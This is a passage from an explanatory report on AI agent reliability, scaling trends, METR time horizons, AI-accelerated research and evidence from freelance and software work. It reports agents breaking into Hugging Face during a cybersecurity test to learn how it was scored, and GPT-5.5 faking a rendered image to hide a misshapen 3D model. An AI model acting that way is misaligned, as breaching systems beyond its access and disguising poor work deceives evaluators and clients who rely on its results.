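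The team also corrected a mistake in an earlier preprint, whose formula overestimated the variation between runs and so gave any task with mixed results a score of 0. Four readers noticed the problem independently. With the corrected formula, an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. *New Paper*, a post about the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, had given a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The tracker's corrected averages run from 55% to 87%, but the two ranges aren't strictly comparable because the team also added models and repaired its GAIA setup. In the old setup, some agents could find the answers in a stored file or on websites that hosted copies of the test, and missing software made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. The conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy still held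 after all these changes.

The finding that agents cope well with broken tools is weaker than it looks. In the code that Rabanser and colleagues print in their appendix, the program that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls would reach the agent as failures. *Claw-Eval* (2026) caused up to 60% of calls to fail or stall. Its agents still completed nearly as many tasks at least once in three attempts as they did without faults, but far fewer in all three. Even for the most resilient model, Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between the two figures doubled to about 20 points.

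Some difficulties don't go away when an agent tries again. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) used 202,290 runs to compare clean tasks with versions that added hazards to the agent's surroundings. The five models that did best on the clean versions saw their scores fall from 92.9% to 46.3% when hazards were combined. Most of the loss came from tasks that a model could no longer solve in any of its four attempts. The strongest models also became less consistent. Claw-Eval's faults occurred at random, so another attempt could avoid them, but the hazards in this study were presumably still there on the next attempt.

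The choice of measures also involves judgement. The Princeton team gives the three dimensions equal weight and tests each set of tasks with a single harness. It accepts that users may want different weights, since a brainstorming assistant, for example, should produce different ideas each time. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that measures of consistency can rank the same models in opposite orders. Claude was more consistent than Gemini in the number of steps it took on each run, but less consistent in the code it wrote. However, the Princeton team chose its measures before running the experiments, so it could not have picked the ones that best supported its view.

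### Studies that found larger gains

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, reached a more optimistic conclusion in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They compared successive models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the same harness with the same large budgets, giving each model five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. They measured reliability as the share of attempts that succeeded on tasks the model had solved at least twice. Newer models were more reliable on five of six tests, which covered software, mathematics, cybersecurity and expert knowledge. The exception was a test of medical advice. In mathematics and cybersecurity, the gains were larger on harder tasks.

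Both teams could be right about the same models. Suppose an old model never solves a task and its successor solves it three times out of five. The Princeton measure of consistency falls from 1 to 0.04, while McFadyen and colleagues record the task as newly within reach. If the next model solves it every time, both measures improve. A new model can therefore be more dependable on the tasks its predecessor could do, while also solving new tasks only some of the time.

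*ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation problems, shows that success can be less repeatable on harder tasks. In three runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18 of 32 easy tasks at least once and 7 every time. It solved 11 of 34 hard tasks at least once, but only 1 every time.

The British study also had more forgiving rules. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a single attempt, which counted as a success if any answer was correct. In some runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was right. These rules suit programming, where an agent can test its work and try again, but not a refund that goes out as soon as the agent approves it. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests.

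A smaller study, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), avoids this complication. It ran two models three times on finding the root cause of a failure. Moving from Luna to the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Luna could already solve most of the cases some of the time, so nearly all the benefit of using Sol was greater consistency. The study covers only one kind of work and one pair of models, but it shows that a general improvement in a model can make it much more reliable.

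Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in reliability. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on 100 changes to real software projects, running each model five times on every task. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to the choice of tasks. Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once but only nine every time, while Astra fully solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. Of the tasks each model solved at least once, Astra solved 42% every time and Opus 5.5 solved 19% every time.

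These rates would probably be higher on everyday work, because the researchers chose tasks that current models found difficult. But they also excluded and reran attempts that hit the step or output limit, including 27 by Opus 5.5, and a customer would count those as failures. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar spread between models on a different set of 50 repeated tasks. The result changed on 18% of the tasks for the most stable model and 46% for the least stable, although the average score hardly moved.

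### Whether enough ability makes reliability redundant

An optimist can object that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully state complete confidence every time. Highly accurate agents must also be fairly consistent, even if they sometimes fail. Under the consistency formula, an agent that is right 95% of the time can't score below 0.81, and one that is right 99% of the time can't score below 0.96.

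Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability and accuracy must converge at perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep designing harder ones. Their post about the preprint adds that an agent working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They doubt that LLM-based agents are on course to reach that level.

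The accuracy an agent needs depends on how many tasks it handles and how much harm each mistake does. An agent that handled 1,000 refunds a day with 99% accuracy would get about ten wrong. If the company could identify the likely errors from the agent's confidence ratings, an employee could review a few dozen cases. Otherwise, the company would have to check all 1,000 or accept the losses. A programmer who reads every change before using it can tolerate a far less accurate agent. Long tasks require higher accuracy at each step, because errors multiply and the whole job has to be right.

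In the same post, Rabanser and colleagues point out that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because accuracy is improving faster. If the trend they measured continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They don't believe it will, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. If they are right, agents that took two years to get from 90% to 99% would need another six to reach 99.999%.

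## Measured trends up to the human level and past it

Many sceptics expect diminishing returns in ability as well as in reliability. They think each gain in ability will take many times as much computing power as the last, until developers can't pay for the next one. If so, progress should slow, perhaps well short of human level. Several measures of AI progress now cover enough years to check this prediction.

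### The argument that scaling runs out

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to the computing power, data and parameters used in training. For computing power alone, the usual formula relates the loss *L* to the computing power *C* as *L* ∝ *C*^(−*κ*), where *κ* is a small constant. If *κ* is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰).

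In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Toby Ord found the same ratio on a published graph, where the loss fell from 6 to 3 as computing power rose a millionfold. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that developers had managed one such halving and might conceivably manage another, but that a third would probably be "game over".

At constant prices, a million times the computing power would raise the cost of a $10 million training run to $10 trillion. Data would also run short. Under a common rule of thumb, developers enlarge the network and its training text in equal proportion, so a millionfold increase in computing power calls for about a thousand times as much text. Electricity use would grow a millionfold too, unless chips and software became more efficient. Both keep improving, but a developer that quadrupled its computing power every year would still need ten years to increase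 it a millionfold.

The argument is weaker than these figures suggest, because loss is logarithmic and doesn't directly measure ability. In the usual units, a model with a loss of 6 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between about 400 equally likely ones, while a model with a loss of 3 is choosing between about 20. That is a much larger improvement than "halving the error" implies, and the formula doesn't show how many more tasks the better model can do. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale measures AI ability in equal units, so neither "hitting a wall" nor "improving exponentially" has a clear meaning until someone specifies the measure.

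Gary Marcus made the best-known claim of this kind in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That claim is about the limit of one method, and it could be true even if AI kept improving quickly by other means. The title suggests more broadly that progress in deep learning was stalling, which the measurements below contradict.

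Developers found other ways to improve models that had already learned to predict text. They used reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and, from late 2024, also trained models to reason at length before answering. Both methods can improve a model without lowering its loss on ordinary text. The resulting systems are still deep learning, although Marcus can say that scaling alone was not enough.

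The newer methods also have diminishing returns. Reasoning often has to get several times longer for each equal gain in score. Reinforcement learning was easy to scale up at first because it was a tiny share of the cost of training, but that advantage can't last. If it takes 1% of the budget, a developer can increase it tenfold and spend only 9% more overall. Once it takes half, the same increase multiplies the budget by five and a half. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 figures, predicted for this reason that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, Ord likewise expected the boost from growing computing power to weaken, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

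### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress since then is METR's time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. METR began with three sets of tasks. SWAA consists of single steps that take seconds, HCAST of software tasks that take minutes or hours, and RE-Bench of day-long problems in machine-learning research. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries each task about eight times.

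METR then fits the S-shaped curve described earlier, which relates a model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

As before, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness. If *β* is 1, the model completes half the tasks of length *h*, a third of those twice as long and 80% of those a quarter as long. METR plots the horizons of successive models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time.

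The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in a few minutes. The method works only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied it to other fields and excluded from its main analysis any test where human time barely predicted AI success.

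### From minutes to a working week

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

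The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. METR's March correction, described earlier, lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is small compared with a rise of several hundredfold.

The figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Measuring a horizon precisely requires many tasks shorter and longer than it. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, the fitted curve falls to 50% at a length greater than that of most tasks in the test, and a few results can move that point by many hours. METR also said in June that its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

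METR added longer tasks in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The figure for Astra comes from this update, as reported by The Information and relayed in Faisal's (2026) news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The article also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

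Estimates of the doubling time vary because researchers fit the trend from different start dates. METR's original figure was about seven months, for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 it estimated 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.2 months in May 2026, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a doubling "roughly every four months". Comparing the first and last rows of the table gives about four and a half months.

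These differences matter when people extrapolate the trend. In a year, horizons grow by a factor of 3.3 if they double every seven months, 8 if they double every four months, and 17 if they double every 89 days. Going from a working week to a working year requires between five and six doublings, which would take 20 months at the latest rate and more than three years at the original one. Both optimists and those who expect slower progress can therefore find a trend that fits their view, but none of the published estimates shows a slowdown by November 2026.

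### A combined index and a hard mathematics test

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how difficult each test is and how capable each model is by finding the values that best fit all the scores. It can then compare models that were given different tests, and continue the index after models score near the maximum on older ones. Epoch scored GPT-4 at 125.8, o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model) at about 142, GPT-5 at 150 and Astra at 167. It found that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and it put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

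OpenAI's own version of the index has risen at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, based on the models METR tested. By this rule, Epoch's rate implies a doubling every 4.3 months and OpenAI's implies one every 3.7 months. These figures agree with METR's partly because the rule comes from METR's results, but the index's steady rise is evidence that METR's trend was not limited to a few software tasks.

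FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In June 2026, Epoch issued a corrected set of 43 problems after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September, then solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

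The two problem sets differ, so the full rise from 5% to nearly 100% is not a like-for-like comparison. Flawed problems may have caused some of the early failures. Even so, a test designed to be extremely difficult lasted about 14 months. A mathematician's job also includes deciding which problems are worth solving, which FrontierMath does not test because its problems are already chosen.

### How far the trends can be trusted

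The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so a model needs much less improvement to progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. This probably made progress after GPT-4 look faster than it was. But difficulty rises almost steadily above 30 minutes, so the unevenness can't explain the fast growth since early 2025.

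The human times are uncertain because few people attempted some tasks and nobody completed others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, accounted for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were more sensitive. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time. It would distort the trend only if it varied with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people, and the reanalysis had no data to test that.

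Another objection is that models have seen the answers in training. This may have inflated scores on published mathematics competitions, as Shojaee and colleagues suspected. It explains the time-horizon trend less convincingly, because a day-long programming task seldom has a short answer to memorise, and contamination would have to spread to longer tasks with each new model. A more serious possibility is that developers train models on similar tasks. The gains would then be real but narrower than they appear on the graph.

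Agents can also cheat. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Suppose a model honestly completes 40% of tasks of a certain length, cheats on 20% and fails the rest. Its success rate is 60% if testers count cheating as success and 40% if they count it as failure, so its 50% horizon can come out longer or shorter than that length. A doubling time based on recent models can therefore depend on how testers count cheating.

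A 50% success rate is low for anyone who wants to rely on the result. Naam gives Mythos Preview a time horizon of four hours at 80% success, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%. On METR's tasks, however, the 80% horizon has also been doubling about every four months, so requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon without obviously slowing its growth.

Real work may differ from METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a definite test of success. Colleagues often give each other vague requests that depend on months of shared context. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who circulate the graph often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, although the graph measures software tasks. Naam, a technology writer, compared METR's trend with records of what agents did inside two AI companies. He estimated the agents' 80% horizon at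 about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons projected from METR's trend were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of this gap comes from how METR times people. An expert who already knows a piece of software may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR uses, so a task that METR counts as ten hours might take the company's own staff one hour. Dividing Naam's ratios by ten still leaves a gap of three to four times.

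Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. In its November update to *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reported that agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. METR's curve, fitted to the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, which is one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

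This calculation is rough, and the 80% figures lie far below the range of tasks that OpenAI reported. But it shows how the same data can support both optimists about the pace of progress and sceptics about reliability. If agents had simply become able to do longer tasks of every kind, both horizons would have grown at the same rate. According to iXBT, OpenAI also warns that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates understate the progress.

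For its November update, METR tested models on work that is harder to check. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Reinforcement learning is hard to use for such work because no program can check whether an answer is good, so the trend on software tasks may be a poor guide to how quickly models will improve at this work.

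### How long machines take to pass from beginner to champion

AI can take many years to improve from the level of an ordinary person to that of the best person. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman. Human ratings run from around 800 to a record of 2882, so the programs gained a little over 40 points a year on average. At that rate, a program rated 1600, the level of a decent club player, would have needed about 30 more years to reach the record.

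Other games took less time, though still decades. Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Korzekwa (2020) estimates that this took about 21 years in the strategy game StarCraft. Image recognition improved much faster. AI Impacts found that programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a test of naming the object in a photograph.

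People who expect slow progress can use these records to argue that AI will spend a long time between ordinary and expert ability. But small groups of programmers built most of the early chess and Go programs, on computers that were very slow by later standards. LLMs have had far more money and computing power, and an improvement to one often helps with many tasks. Chess and Go are also not typical of human work, since researchers chose them partly because the best players are so much better than beginners.

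Progress did not stop at human level in any of these games. Chess programs kept improving for at least 11 years after they passed the best players. They could do so because their goal was to win, which did not limit them to a grandmaster's level as imitating one would have. LLMs begin by imitating human text, which is a reason to expect them to level off near the ability of the people who wrote it. Reinforcement learning removes that reason wherever a program can check the result. Human level may be more of an obstacle in fields such as philosophy, where people have to judge the result.

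### AI that speeds up AI research

The trends would steepen if AI made AI research much faster. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The percentage shows how much of the work AI does, and it could rise without research speeding up in proportion, or at all.

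Anthropic has a separate threshold for speed, reached when AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its case on automated research inadequately supported, partly because it relied on a small survey with coarse questions. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said again in August that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks.

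The results, published on 5 November as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), suggested the opposite. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty.

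Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. The new figure also depends on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, though he finds the case for acceleration persuasive.

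According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and he cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster pace. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is 17% above Epoch's 14 for the industry since late 2024, much less than a doubling, although the two versions of the index may not match exactly.

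Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls, where users of its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate for some kinds of work, the company as a whole would speed up far less. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

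OpenAI's figures show that some parts of research might stay slow. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code to run models for users. Most of the researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with the main ideas behind Astra. METR found similar limits in an experiment on NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, human competitors needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement in speed, and much of that went into ideas that failed. Six AI models each started from a highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000, but made only small contributions.

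Whether a speed-up keeps growing depends on the strength of the feedback. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the strength of its feedback. Suppose a 1% gain in ability speeds up research enough to produce a further 0.5% gain. That gain produces another 0.25%, then 0.125%, and the feedback dies out as the total approaches 2%, double the original gain. If each 1% gain led to a further gain of more than 1%, every round would be larger than the last, and the acceleration would sustain itself.

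Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated in September 2026 that the loops were not yet strong enough for this, although they seemed to be strengthening. The estimate is compatible with a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, because AI can make research much faster without each improvement leading to a larger one. In an earlier METR (2026) note about the paper, two of its authors called their calibration "very loose". They were least certain about how much the discovery of better algorithms would speed up as models became more capable. They also listed several ways an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. METR's team at Anthropic saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not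 confident in its conclusion.

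## Evidence from AI at work

If AI is improving as fast as the tests suggest, people should be getting more done with it. Researchers have looked for this effect in freelance projects, software companies, app stores and scientific research. Most of the gains they found are smaller than expected from recent test scores, and it is often hard to tell whether the shortfall is due to the AI or to the way people use it.

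### Why a high score may not carry over to a job

Requests at work are often vaguer than test questions and depend on shared context. A new employee who doesn't know what goes into "the usual summary for the board" can ask a colleague, but an agent may guess instead. Tests also tend to count every mistake equally, though at work a wrong digit in a bank transfer can do far more harm than a clumsy phrase in an email.

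Someone also has to check the result. Suppose an employee needs 60 minutes to write a report. She can instead spend 5 minutes instructing an agent and 15 minutes checking its draft, then write the report herself if the draft is no good. If 80% of the drafts are good, a report takes her 32 minutes on average. But if she has to trace every figure to its source, and checking takes 45 minutes, the average rises to 62 minutes with the same success rate, and she would do better without the agent.

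Weak results at work can therefore have several causes. An agent may be unable to do the job however often it tries, or it may succeed too unreliably for its work to be worth checking. It may also be good enough already, but companies have not yet adopted it or reorganised their work around it. Inability would support the ceiling claim only if it persisted as models improved, and unreliability supports the reliability claim. Slow adoption delays the economic effects of AI but supports neither claim, because a machine could reach human level years before most employers used it.

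### AI as a normal technology

The fullest case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, and they argue against treating it as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal doesn't mean they think it will matter little.

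Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. In slides of the same title for the World Bank, Narayanan uses LLMs as an example of invention and an AI code editor, a product built on them, as an example of innovation. Diffusion begins with early users, such as individuals who make simple apps with AI, and continues as people and organisations adapt. The stages can move at different speeds. A developer can release a better model within months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test a product, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. In fields where errors are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

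The essay's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and routines around many small motors. The essay also argues that exam results are a poor guide to economic effects, because a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions.

Early adoption has been faster than this precedent suggests. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, sooner than the personal computer or the internet did. But this figure doesn't show how much of their work people give to AI, and occasionally asking a chatbot for advice changes an office far less than redesigning factories changed manufacturing.

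*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. It concedes that they are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

People who expect faster change have a stronger argument when it comes to AI research itself, because a company that uses its own models to build better ones does not have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt AI. If the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic continued, much more capable systems could arrive before most employers had adapted to the current ones, and those systems might then help them adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to this case only if AI research also depends on slow steps that models can't speed up.

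### Freelance projects

Researchers can remove the effect of slow adoption by giving an agent a real job. In *Remote Labor Index*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Most came from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and video games. The median project had taken its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

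Each agent receives the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%, or six projects. Some AI leaders had predicted that agents would join the workforce that year. The index lists common reasons for failure, and more than one could apply to a project. About 46% of the failures involved amateurish work and 36% incomplete work, such as a truncated video. In about 18%, files were corrupt, empty or in the wrong format.

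The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had completed 15.8% of projects, or about 38, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The testers had also improved the conditions by giving agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a separate critic agent that sent poor work back for revision. They had raised the usual budget from $30 to $50 per project, and allowed Fable 5 $150 because it costs more to run. Better conditions probably explain part of the sixfold rise, but Opus 4.8 had nearly the same setup as Fable 5 and completed about half as many projects.

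The projects offer little support for a ceiling, since the best score rose so quickly. But in mid-2026, agents still could not deliver much of the skilled work. The Center for AI Safety published three examples of Fable 5's work, and none would have satisfied a client. Its 3D model of an engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but up close the prongs were crude and rounded. A score of 100% would be above the human level, though, because a second freelancer would not match the first on every project either.

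Unlike the laboratory studies of consistency, the index doesn't repeat each task, so it can't fully distinguish tasks an agent can't do from tasks it does unreliably. Some failures suggest carelessness more than lack of skill, since an agent that can make a video can presumably also check that the file opens.

AI work has become harder to judge as it has improved. The testers built an automated judge and tuned it to match people's judgments of older models' work. When they used it on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, it overestimated their automation rates by a factor of two to three. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a photorealistic picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was misshapen. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. A client would have to do the same, so more polished work can take longer to check even if it contains fewer mistakes.

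On these projects, unlike on METR's software tasks, the success rate did not fall as human working time increased. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A week-long time horizon in software therefore doesn't imply that an agent can do even an hour of design work.

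Progress looks smoother on purely written work. In the MIT study *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI performed more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI had improved broadly and continuously, with few sudden jumps in particular kinds of work.

Even AI that scored high on these tests would still be some way from full automation. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and noted that the tasks are well defined and self-contained. Many jobs also involve finding out what the client wants, but the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need direct contact with clients. Epoch AI, which published the review, later gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and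 drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) concluded in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" automate Epoch's work.

### Programmers with and without AI

Most AI at work assists a person instead of replacing one. The best-known experiment on its effect is a trial by METR, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

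The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

The trial is good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. It is weaker evidence about programmers in general, because the participants knew their projects extremely well, so they had context the AI tools lacked and worked quickly without them. The tools also dated from the first half of 2025.

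METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The new programmers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger.

The trial had become difficult to run because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Participants who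 ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took. METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

Surveys avoid these difficulties, but respondents can again misjudge how much AI helps them. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed can rise more than value if people use AI for things they would otherwise not have bothered to do. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

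### From code to finished products

Company records can show what happens over a longer period. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

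The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of this rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer before and after adopting it, relative to colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use at April's level multiplied pull requests by 1.46.

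Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods compared adopters only with people who had not adopted the tools yet. They gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant. He and his colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

Developers don't seem to have split the same work into smaller pull requests to meet a target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They worked slightly more days, but this accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

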